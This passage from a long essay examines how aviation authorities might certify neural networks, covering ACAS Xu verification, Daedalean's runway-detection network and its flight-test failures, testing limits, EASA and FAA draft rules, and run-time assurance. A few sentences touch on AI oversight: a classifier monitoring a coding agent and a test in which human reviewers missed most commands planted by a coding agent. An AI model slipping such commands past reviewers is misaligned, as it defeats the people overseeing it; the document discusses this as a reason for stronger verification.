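*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) has since extended the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, but it still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign of the method's potential for real-world networks. Approval in aviation has lagged behind the research. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that no certification process was yet available for AI-based systems. They proposed a way of defining the conditions in which a network must work, and tested it on a collision avoidance system with compressed tables.

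Werner and colleagues also describe a hybrid called Safety Net, which saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. Because the original table is finite, engineers on the ground can compare the network with every entry and store corrections wherever the two disagree. For a system that only has to reproduce a table, this may be more useful than proving a few properties, but it also preserves any mistakes in the table.

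### Choosing what to prove

In the Reluplex study, researchers chose properties to show what their program could do. An authority deciding whether to approve a network would need a list meant to cover dangerous behaviours, and would have to ask which ones were missing. Pilots, controllers and accident investigators would be well placed to suggest some. People found the ten reversals in 21 seconds, for example, by examining individual encounters, and the team then turned the finding into a rule.

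Stroeve found another possible problem in ACAS Xu's guidance for keeping drones well apart. In one simulation, two drones flew on paths that converged at 45 degrees, and both remote pilots followed the guidance exactly. The drones kept pushing each other off course, and neither reached its destination. A network that copied the table perfectly would give the same guidance and lead to the same result. Proving that each piece of guidance met some safety property would not rule this out, because the problem appears only when two aircraft respond to each other over several minutes.

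## A neural network that finds the runway

Engineers can check an ACAS Xu network against the table it is meant to reproduce, which contains the right answer for every entry. A network that detects runways in camera pictures has no such table, because nobody can list every possible view of every runway with the correct answer beside it. Engineers instead train the network on a sample of pictures and then have to show that it will work on views outside that sample.

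The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying how to show this in 2019 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software. Their first joint project used a camera-based landing system as its example, and EASA published the results in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project, which used a system that spots other aircraft. Daedalean then spent a year with the FAA applying the resulting method to the landing system, and wrote the report on that work, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). The report is not FAA policy, but it is useful evidence because it describes the system's failures in detail.

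### How the landing system works

A camera under the wing takes six pictures a second, and one neural network looks for runways in them. Ordinary software follows the chosen runway from picture to picture and passes a small crop of each picture to another network, which estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape and position. Ordinary software then combines these with the runway's real width, taken from a database, to calculate where the aircraft is.

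The evidence needed depends on whether a pilot or an autopilot uses the network's guidance. Daedalean's engineers rated undetected wrong guidance as "major" if a pilot uses the system as an aid in daylight, because the pilot can look out of the window and correct the approach. They rated the same error "catastrophic" if an autopilot follows the guidance with no human involved. The required development assurance level rises from C to A, although the network is the same. The lower rating relies on a pilot noticing the problem, as Boeing's rating of MCAS did, but here the pilot can check the guidance by looking at the runway.

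### Why nobody can trace the weights

In ordinary aviation software, developers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and trace the code back to a requirement, so a reviewer can find out what any line is for. The network that measures the runway is a group of four networks, each with about 2.25 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. No requirement explains the value of any one of those roughly nine million weights. Developers can trace the code that multiplies and adds them, but they could use much the same code for a network trained to do an unrelated task.

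The usual tests of the code are no more help. The level A tests check the decisions in a program, and a network's code contains few of them. Processing one picture exercises nearly all of that code but shows very little about how the network will handle the next picture.

Luettig and colleagues argue that the difficulty arises because data specify the network's behaviour. Learning assurance therefore requires planned evidence that the data, training and testing of a learned system support its intended use. Reviewers focus less on the code and more on where the images came from.

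### From a V to a W

Aerospace engineers often draw development as a V. They work down the left side, breaking the aircraft's requirements into detailed ones for each component, and write the software at the bottom. They then work up the right side, testing each level against its requirements.

EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W. On the first downstroke, engineers set requirements, collect data and choose a training method. They train the network at the bottom, then test it on the upstroke to the middle peak, using the computers they developed it on. On the second downstroke, they convert the network for the aircraft's computer. On the last upstroke, they test the converted version, check the data again and confirm that the system meets its original requirements. The earlier test helps them find the source of a fault, because if the network passes it and fails later, the conversion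 probably caused the fault.

### Where the system may work

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is approved to work. For this one, Balduzzi and colleagues specify, among other things:

- a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway
- an approach angle between 2.5 and 8 degrees
- daylight, with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon and visibility of more than 4 kilometres
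- a hard runway whose markings are clearly visible, so not one covered in snow

These limits become requirements for the data. The pictures should cover the whole domain, with each part appearing roughly as often as pilots will encounter it. To check this, the engineers divided the possible positions of the aircraft into 1,000 boxes and found pictures for about 700. Most of the empty boxes were positions that are dangerous to fly in, so there was good reason to have no pictures of them, but this leaves less evidence about approaches that are already going wrong. The engineers also needed more pictures of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres.

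Filling every box soon becomes impossible as measurements are added. The 1,000 boxes come from splitting three measurements into ten ranges each, and six measurements would give a million. Someone also has to choose the measurements, and the coverage chart can look complete even if it omits a feature of the landscape that confuses the network.

### Keeping the test pictures apart

Daedalean used more than 200,000 real pictures from 14 airports and about 30,000 computer-generated ones. People marked the runway in each real picture by hand, which took about 20 seconds a picture, or more than 1,100 hours in total. The developers inspected samples of the marked pictures and could accept or reject a batch, but could not correct it themselves. Daedalean also stored a digital fingerprint of each set of files, so a reviewer could later tell which pictures had produced which network.

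Engineers divide such pictures into three sets: a training set for adjusting the network's weights, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set that they leave alone until they have chosen a final version. The validation set can't serve as the final test, because developers who repeatedly pick the version with the best validation score are in effect training on those pictures too. Ideally, a different team builds the test set from the written requirements, which also shows whether the requirements are clear enough for someone else to follow.

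For this project, Daedalean's engineers used the validation set in place of a separate test set, because the design was unfinished and test images would have been expensive to collect and label. Their results are therefore likely to be somewhat optimistic.

### Training, and runways the network had not met

When the engineers first trained the runway finder, its errors kept falling on the training pictures but rose on the validation pictures. This is overfitting, in which a network in effect memorises its examples. The engineers simplified the network and varied the pictures more, but the resulting version performed poorly on both sets. After further adjustments, a fourth version did well on both.

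The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on the data used to develop it and its average error on everything in its domain. The size of the gap depends heavily on which unseen pictures one considers. The table gives results from partway through training for the runway-measuring network's estimate of where the near end of the runway lies. The network also outputs a margin of error for each estimate, and about 68 per cent of the true errors should fall within it.

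| Validation pictures | Median error | 95th percentile error | Errors within the stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures held back from training | 1.6 pixels | 18.3 pixels | 76% |
| Runways left out of training entirely | 17.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels | 27% |

The top row makes the network look more accurate than it is, because some of those pictures were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training picture. On unfamiliar runways, the median error was about eleven times as large, and the stated margins were far too narrow. The narrow margins are worse for safety than the larger errors, because the software that smooths the position estimates uses the margins to weight the network's output.

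The engineers also tested which parts of the picture the network used. A runway network might depend on a nearby road, much as the wolf and husky classifier depended on snow. Blurring the runway nearly always increased errors much more than blurring the background did. At the Swiss airfield of Buochs, however, the network used the surroundings more as the aircraft came closer. The test supports the claim that the network mostly measures runways, but it covers only the approaches the engineers examined.

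### Onto the aircraft

Engineers train a network on powerful computers and may then have to shrink it to run on the aircraft, for example by rounding its weights. Such changes can alter its outputs. Cima and colleagues therefore consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold on the aircraft, and engineers must repeat the tests on the aircraft's hardware.

A flight test in Florida in March 2021 showed why. Daedalean fitted a prototype to a small Cessna and flew 18 approaches over two flights, with FAA staff observing. The onboard computer was so slow that it could search for runways only once every 1.4 seconds. On two approaches with deliberately sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. No one could have predicted this from the accuracy scores in the table.

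The prototype ran on a graphics processor, a type of chip that is hard to certify for aircraft. EASA and Daedalean had analysed whether such chips could meet aviation's hardware rules. EASA says the 2021 public report left out this analysis for confidentiality reasons, and that Daedalean released it more than two years later, in January 2024.

Some faults lay outside the network. On one approach, the system slightly underestimated the distance to the runway because the database had the wrong runway width, and perfect estimates from the network would not have corrected the error.

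### Unfamiliar pictures

A network produces an answer for any picture, including one with no runway in it. While the Cessna was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. Daedalean's design includes monitors to catch such cases. One uses ordinary software to check that the aircraft's position and the picture's brightness, contrast and sharpness are within the approved limits. Another rejects a picture if the four networks' answers differ too much or their uncertainty estimates are too high.

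Balduzzi and colleagues tested the uncertainty monitor on false detections collected in flight. At the setting they chose, it had a precision of 98.6 per cent and a recall of 96.4 per cent, so it made a small but noticeable number of mistakes in both directions. This is a good result for the kind of unfamiliar picture they had collected, but it can't show how the monitor would handle kinds nobody had thought of.

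The four networks are also less independent than they look, because they share a design and training data and differ only in the random numbers from which training started. If the training pictures include no deserts, all four may make the same mistake over a desert and agree with each other. The engineers accept that a full assessment would have to study and justify the differences in how the networks fail.

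These monitors were unfinished, so the team switched them off for the flight test. The system went on giving guidance after sunset, outside its operational design domain. The guidance was useful, but the team had no evidence beforehand that it would be. A simpler safeguard, withholding guidance when uncertainty is too high, did work at an airport absent from the training data. On two of four approaches to one runway there, the system could not determine which of two parallel runways was the correct one, and its uncertainty was so high that it gave no guidance. A pilot can manage without guidance, but an autopilot would need another way to land.

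### Why the statistical bounds are too loose

Learning theory offers a way to limit the generalisation gap mathematically. Let $E_{\text{in}}$ be the average error on a sample and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average error over the whole domain. A typical bound has the form

$$P\left(E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}<\varepsilon\right)>1-\delta$$

This means that, for all but a share $\delta$ of samples, the true error exceeds the measured error by less than $\varepsilon$. An authority would want both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ to be tiny.

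In older bounds, $\varepsilon$ depends on the complexity of the network. In a simplified version for a network that is either right or wrong about each picture, $\varepsilon$ is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ measures complexity and $n$ is the number of training pictures. If $d$ is 2.25 million, the number of weights in one of Daedalean's networks, and $n$ is 200,000, $\varepsilon$ is about 3.35. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is less than about 335 percentage points above the measured one, which is true of any network. Newer bounds are tighter but still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed an accuracy of only just over 5 per cent for an image-recognition network that scored 65 per cent in tests.

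Engineers can get much tighter bounds by testing the finished network on fresh pictures. Daedalean's engineers calculated that a million pictures would determine the average error to within about 0.03 of the network's stated margin. Collecting them would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks.

That is feasible, but the calculation has several weaknesses. The engineers did not have the million pictures and assumed those pictures would give the same results as the validation set. They left out one runway because its errors were clearly biased. Above all, a crash is more likely to come from a rare large error than from a slightly wrong average. To say anything about large errors, the engineers assumed errors follow a bell curve, but their own charts show the fit is worst at the extremes.

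### Three billion hours without a failure

An authority could ignore the inside of the network and simply count failures. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record is the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

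If all 18 approaches in Florida had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been about 15 per cent. The table applies the rule to the limits for large aircraft, treating each flight hour as a trial and assuming a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity of failure | Permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|---|
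| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Testing is therefore practical for an aid that a pilot can overrule, but not feasible for a system whose error would be catastrophic. Any significant change to the network would also weaken the evidence from earlier hours of testing.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that such testing would take far too long for any life-critical software. The paper also argued that combining several separately written programs would not avoid the problem, because no experiment can show that the programs fail independently at such low rates. This objection is stronger for Daedalean's four networks, which share their training data. Littlewood and Strigini (1993),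 in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit with a different argument. Someone who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, can give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

Counting the pictures in a video overstates how much evidence they provide. A 90-second approach at six pictures a second gives 540 pictures, but consecutive ones look almost identical, so an error in one tends to persist in the next. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 pictures. On that basis, 540 pictures provide about as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and a million provide about as much as 56,000.

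Even those 30 share a runway, a camera and the day's weather. In a test of whether the system works at an unfamiliar airport, each airport is closer to one trial, however many pictures the engineers take there. If the system performed perfectly at 14 new airports chosen at random, its failure rate across airports could still be 19 per cent.

### What better tools can and can't do

EASA commissioned a two-year project to find methods for the hardest steps of the W-shaped process. The contractors were the aerospace consultancy Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They tried their methods on air traffic speech recognition, inspection of aircraft for damage, and ACAS Xu. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarised the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. The results are encouraging about the process but show how much of it still depends on expert judgement.

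They identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. Ideally, a tool would measure each factor separately, but none of the tools they tested could isolate even a few. The tools gave useful hints, but experts had to interpret them. Statistical bounds worked well for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep networks, which most image recognition uses.

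Robustness, which means that performance holds up when the input changes, posed a similar problem. Most methods could verify it only locally. Engineers might prove that slightly brightening one picture won't change the network's answer, but the proof doesn't cover other pictures. Networks with few inputs are an exception, which helps explain why researchers have had more success with proofs about ACAS Xu than about networks that process camera images.

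Galibert and colleagues aimed for 95 per cent accuracy in damage inspection, but they point out that it also matters how the remaining 5 per cent of errors are distributed. A system that occasionally misses a harmless scratch is very different from one that always misses the same kind of serious dent. They recommend combining several methods, which seems sensible, although someone must still decide when the combined evidence is enough.

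### How close this is to approval

In March 2024, EASA issued guidance with objectives for learned systems that assist people or work alongside them, but said the objectives were not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". That November, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. In 2025, Werner and colleagues still found no certification process for AI-based systems, and the European rules that would adopt learning assurance are only proposals.

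Daedalean's projects with the two authorities were research, and neither authority was deciding whether to approve a product. The FAA project treated landing guidance for small private aircraft as a low-risk place to start. The system would be optional equipment for a pilot flying in good visibility. Starting there is probably the most realistic route to a first approval, because testing can verify the failure rates involved.

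An outsider can learn details of the FAA project, including the operating limits, the gaps in the data and the worst errors, and Daedalean shared videos of the test approaches. Repeating the assessment would also require the pictures and the trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues list the kinds of performance target such a system should have, such as the probability of missing a visible runway, but do not give the values at which an authority would have refused it.

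## Proposed rules for learned systems in aircraft

When Daedalean flew its landing system in 2021, neither EASA nor the FAA had rules for approving a learned system, one whose behaviour comes from training on data. Both authorities are now working on such rules. They agree that training must stop before the system enters service, but they put different weight on how a developer built the system and how well the finished version performs. Pilots' unions object to giving AI any authority over a flight, however good the evidence for it.

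### Europe's first draft

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first of two stages. The draft sets general requirements for AI anywhere in aviation, and a second draft will tie them to the existing rules for each area. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to them, so the draft was not yet binding.

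EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. The table's sources are a paper EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific regulators, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's guidance.

| Level | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the system |
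| 1A | Sharpens what the person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help with the person's goal | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Acts automatically towards a shared goal | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions | Can step in, perhaps from a distance |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions | Cannot override |

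NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's scale. A coding agent that asks before every command would sit at roughly Level 1B, although EASA did not design the scale for coding agents. Auto mode moves the agent towards 3A, because it mostly acts alone and returns to the person after its actions are repeatedly blocked.

A second scale measures how much harm an error could do. EASA told Halldale that the draft initially limits how critical an AI system may be. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will not at first accept learned components at development assurance levels A or B, the two most demanding. A developer can't avoid this limit by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

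Under that limit, Daedalean's runway network could qualify to aid a pilot (level C) but not to steer an autopilot (level A). The limit also falls near the point where testing stops being practical, since even a large fleet would need ten years of failure-free flying to verify the permitted rate of hazardous failures. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA set the limit because operational experience and accepted methods are lacking. Given the flying time required, experience alone seems unlikely to change the limit soon.

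The limit works only if the severity rating is right. If a developer underrates a failure by expecting too much of pilots, as Boeing did with MCAS, a learned system could be assigned level C and fall within the limit. Whoever rates the severity therefore makes the most important judgement, usually before anyone has tested how pilots respond to the failure.

### No learning in flight

EASA told Halldale that the draft does not permit learning during operation "in certified environments". The developer trains the system beforehand and introduces each new version through a controlled, documented change process. Organisations using the system must define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations and keep records that investigators can trace.

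The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, separates learned AI, which stays the same in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. An authority can examine a learned system and know that the same version will fly. A learning system may change on every flight, so the authority can't qualify each version and would have to approve the learning process itself. The FAA thinks this may take new regulations, such as a requirement to recertify the system periodically. It expected the problem to remain at the research stage for more than three years. Britain's Military Aviation Authority similarly recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed within a defined operational design domain (MAA, 2025).

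A developer may still record data in service and use it to train a better version, but that version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. The time this takes limits how often the developer can update the system. If assurance takes six months, a fault that airlines discover in January stays in the network until July, and the authority must decide whether the aircraft can keep flying in the meantime. A quicker process would shorten the wait but raise the chance that the correction introduces a new fault. The FAA says its future methods should describe "sufficient and proportional" ways to assure a revision, but it has not yet said what those are.

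A frozen network could still perform worse if its surroundings change. For example, an airport may repaint its runway markings in a style that was absent from the training pictures. The FAA would handle this through its ordinary programme for monitoring aircraft in service. The onboard computer may also change. Under EASA's guidance, the developer must then analyse which parts of the assurance work to repeat, because the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

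### The FAA starts with small projects

EASA is writing general guidance before it approves many learned systems. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects and turn the results into policy later. It records what it agrees with each applicant in an "issue paper".

One of the first cases concerned a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes, using a compact neural network in place of a calculation that needs far more computing power. Collins chose it as a trial because it was low-risk. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the function has assurance level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The network got no reduction in requirements for being a small part of a larger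 system.

This account comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works. It also describes an agreement on how to prove compliance, which comes before approval of the function on a particular aircraft. Still, the agreement settles in advance what the applicant must show.

In its roadmap, the FAA planned to issue a draft policy statement by the end of 2024 telling applicants to give early notice of any use of AI. FAA staff would be directly involved in such projects because they are novel, which is a sensible precaution after the 737 MAX. The FAA also planned to issue position papers in early 2026 on specific uses of AI, and thought that methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible within three to five years.

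EASA can also act before its final rules are ready by setting special conditions for a single design. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that systems warning pilots of a runway overrun would probably come first, followed by traffic detection. Higher levels may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. EASA's 2026 paper gives no such date, so 2035 is a weak basis for planning.

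The two routes differ in who can check them. Anyone could comment on EASA's draft, including the people who will fly with the equipment, whereas an issue paper is an agreement between an applicant and the authority. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to publish more detailed papers for common uses, so that other developers can see what to expect.

### Judging the training or the finished network

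Manufacturers sell the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic, and having to produce two different sets of evidence would raise the cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers include Leonardo and Airbus, warn that the cost might stop companies from using machine learning at all. Above all, they want a common standard. They also want the authorities to run joint trial projects and accept each other's findings.

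A joint committee of SAE International, a standards body for engineers, and EUROCAE has been working on machine learning since 2019. Its draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a development process built around learning assurance for learned systems in aircraft and air traffic control. It treats the network and the software that prepares its data as one unit, so engineers can assure them together and then fit the unit into an ordinary system.

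The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers, and only when training finishes before use. Developers can't use the standard for a system that a safety assessment places above Level C. The standard also leaves out information security and human factors, though EUROCAE plans separate reports on both.

Agreement has been slow. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee still has no common position on levels A and B. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Worked examples of how to apply the standard should follow in mid-2027. The delay matters to EASA because it wants to draw on the standard for its own rules.

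The FAA's objection concerns the content. It thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the network that comes out of it. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties that an applicant should set requirements for and then demonstrate:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the network behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
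- how large its errors are likely to be
- how much statistical confidence the applicant has in the outputs
- how far a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover every valid input

The FAA has a point, because a careful process can produce a poor network, as happened with early versions of Daedalean's runway finder. But measurements can be misleading when nobody knows where the data came from. Daedalean's network looked far more accurate on familiar runways than on new ones. An authority that saw only the better figure would have needed to ask how the engineers chose the pictures, which is a question about process. The FAA seems to concede this in the last item on its list.

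The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears, and the committee calls its own approach performance-based. At levels C and D, tests of the finished network can provide much of the evidence needed. At levels A and B, no practical amount of testing would be enough, and nobody has yet shown that a good process can compensate for what testing leaves unproven.

### When no person is present

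On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, the non-binding guidance that it develops ahead of rules. According to EASA (2026), the new issue extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or not present at all. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed the issue as proposed.

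According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, which summarises the opening chapters, EASA describes two ways of overseeing a Level 3 system. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does what a watchful person would otherwise do.

Remote oversight works only if the system can detect that something is wrong. If it identifies a river as a runway, as Daedalean's prototype did, and raises no alert, the supervisor has no reason to check. Someone who does receive an alert needs time to understand it, and the MCAS investigations showed how easily designers underestimate that time.

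With delegated oversight, people make their decisions when they specify and approve the oversight system. The classifier in Claude Code does a similar job. An oversight system adds more protection if it fails in different situations from the system it monitors, so an authority would need evidence about the two together.

The blog post also describes a proposal to give developers credit for harm that AI prevents. Certifiers have traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails. Under the proposal, an EASA board could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the developer shows that the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures.

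The idea has merit, because refusing a system that would prevent ten accidents and cause one leads to nine more accidents. But the developer has to estimate the benefit before the system has much of a record, and has a commercial reason to overestimate it. Boeing's one-in-1,000 adjustment for MCAS shows how far a single estimate can relax a requirement. EASA would let developers run a system in "shadow operations" to collect real data first. That should give good evidence about events that happen every week, but very little about rare accidents.

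### What the AI Act requires of aviation

EASA intends both kinds of oversight to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Delegated oversight seems unlikely to do so on a plain reading, because the article concerns what people must be able to do. But aviation has more room for interpretation than most industries, since the Act's requirements apply to aircraft through aviation law.

In 2026, the EU amended the Act and the aviation regulation together. Parliament approved the changes on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and they came into force on 27 July (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, 2026). Seven articles of the aviation regulation now contain the same new paragraph (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). It requires anyone drafting detailed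 rules on AI safety components under those articles to take "into account" the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Aviation authorities keep their existing powers and procedures.

A duty to take a requirement into account is weaker than a duty to apply it, so in practice aviation's own rule-makers will decide what human oversight means in a cockpit. That makes the consultation on EASA's second draft more important than anything in the Act.

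### What the pilots want

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, take the joint position that an AI system should offer a pilot options and never a fixed outcome. It should show how it selected the options and how confident it is in them. The pilot should choose one or none, and start any action. ECA told Halldale it would caution against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position would exclude Levels 2 and 3.

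The best argument for the proposed rules is that a pilot who is responsible for the outcome needs a matching degree of control and understanding. If the pilot and the system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and the pilot may choose the action that is easiest to defend afterwards over the safest one.

Collision avoidance is a difficult case for the unions' proposed ban on fixed instructions from AI, because ACAS X gives the crew a single instruction to follow at once. The FAA's roadmap counts ACAS X as a product of machine learning, although its designers manually set the penalties used to choose its instructions. Under the unions' rule, the system would have to offer a choice between climbing and descending, and the crews of two converging aircraft could choose the same direction. The unions could reply that ACAS X isn't really AI. But they also want AI to meet the same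 standard as any other aircraft system, and a ban that applied only to AI would be a different standard.

The unions also reject "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or trace. A strict reading of this would exclude Daedalean's networks whatever their test results. EASA asks for explanations that suit the audience, so a pilot would get the few facts needed in the moment and an accident investigator much more. Where nobody can fully explain a network, EASA expects other safety measures to compensate.

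EASA agrees that people matter but warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the human to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover. It suggests that authorities ask whether the role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds would probably have failed that test if anyone had asked for data to support it.

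The same question applies to the unions' own design. A pilot who sees a list of options with confidence scores may take the top one every time. The unions recognise the danger of over-reliance and recommend training, but training did not prevent it in the research on automation bias. Their rule guarantees that a pilot makes the final choice, but someone would still have to measure how often pilots reject a bad first option.

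When automation takes over a task, the FAA's roadmap instead assigns responsibility for that task to the system's designer. The FAA tells people to treat AI as an algorithm and not to describe it as a colleague, because doing so blurs who is responsible for a failure. It writes that AI "cannot be a copilot", though it can perform autopilot functions. EASA's name for Level 2, "human-AI teaming", is the kind of language the FAA wants to avoid.

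### Ability and authority

Eding Yi, an academic adviser at the University of Hong Kong, argues in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) that a system may be able to make a decision without having the authority to make it. Participants in this dispute tend to treat ability and authority as a single question.

Yi imagines a pilotless air taxi flying over a city when a thunderstorm blocks its route. Communications are failing and another aircraft has entered the same corridor. The software may be able to calculate a new route, but someone must already have decided whether the software, a remote operator or air traffic control chooses it, and what counts as "safest". One route might be better for the passengers and another for the people below. Testing can only show how well the software follows a given priority, not whether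 that priority is right.

The opposite problem occurs when a person is formally responsible for an outcome but lacks the time, information or means to affect it. A reviewer who clears fifty requests a day may be in this position.

Under Yi's proposal, regulators and operators would define which decisions the system may make, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may take in an emergency for people to review afterwards. People would not approve every decision, because that would defeat the purpose of automation and could be dangerous. Regulators and operators would also have to consider whether a permission still holds when the weather, the data or the software changes. The MAX shows why this rule-setting and change control belong together, since Boeing gave MCAS much more authority without reassessing it properly.

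Yi presents this as a proposal and does not say how much evidence should justify a given level of authority. EASA's ceiling at level C is a crude answer, but an applicant can at least tell whether a system falls within it.

### When a tool needs its own approval

Engineers also use AI on the ground, for example to inspect aircraft or help with certification documents. Qualifying such a tool means showing that people can rely on its output. EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool would need qualification to a level that matches the risk.

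Suppose an AI tool reads test reports and marks each of 2,000 requirements as met or not met, and an engineer approves every result. EASA's wording seems to lead to these answers:

| What the engineer does | Full check? | Independent check? | Could the tool be exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every report and reaches her own finding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same for every tenth report | No | Yes | No |
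| Checks every result against the tool's own summary | Yes | No | No |
| Approves all 2,000 without looking | No | No | No |

The log contains 2,000 human approvals in every row. If the tool misjudges 1 per cent of the requirements, it makes 20 mistakes. Reading every tenth report would catch about two of them, and approving without looking would catch none. In the last row, the company is relying on the tool just as much as if it had no reviewer, so the exemption does not apply and the tool itself must be qualified.

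A company that claims the exemption should therefore have to prove that its people check the output, and the obvious way to do so is a seeded test. In Anthropic's test of a coding agent, the testers missed most of the planted commands, so their approvals could not count as full verification. In safety-related work, that agent would need to be qualified on its own evidence. Having a second AI tool do the checking would not avoid the problem, because people would then be relying on that tool.

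The exemption is also narrow in practice, because checking all of a tool's output independently often takes about as long as doing the work without the tool. It makes most sense where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. If Reluplex finds an input that makes a collision avoidance network break a safety property, engineers can confirm it by running the network on that input. If it reports that no such input exists, they have no equally quick check, so they would be relying on the program and would have to qualify it.

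EASA's guidance treats training software in the same way. A developer who wants credit for the training process must qualify the tools used in it. EASA prefers developers to rely on those tools as little as possible and to base their evidence on the finished network, which an authority can test without trusting the software that produced it.

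## Run-time assurance in the F-16

An authority can also avoid relying on a learned system for safety by requiring simpler equipment that takes control before the aircraft crosses a limit. In this arrangement, called run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function and switches to a trusted fallback when necessary. The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), monitors a human pilot rather than a learned system. F-16 fighters have carried it since 2014, and it takes control when the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

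In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At the instructor's third call, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. No one on board could have approved the manoeuvre, because the pilot was unconscious.

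### The parts that need to be trusted

Run-time assurance is older than its use with AI. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it in *ASTM F3269* to a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems safely while they run. It proposed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, reliable controller stands by to replace a more capable one that nobody has fully verified. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the approach as "using simplicity to control complexity".

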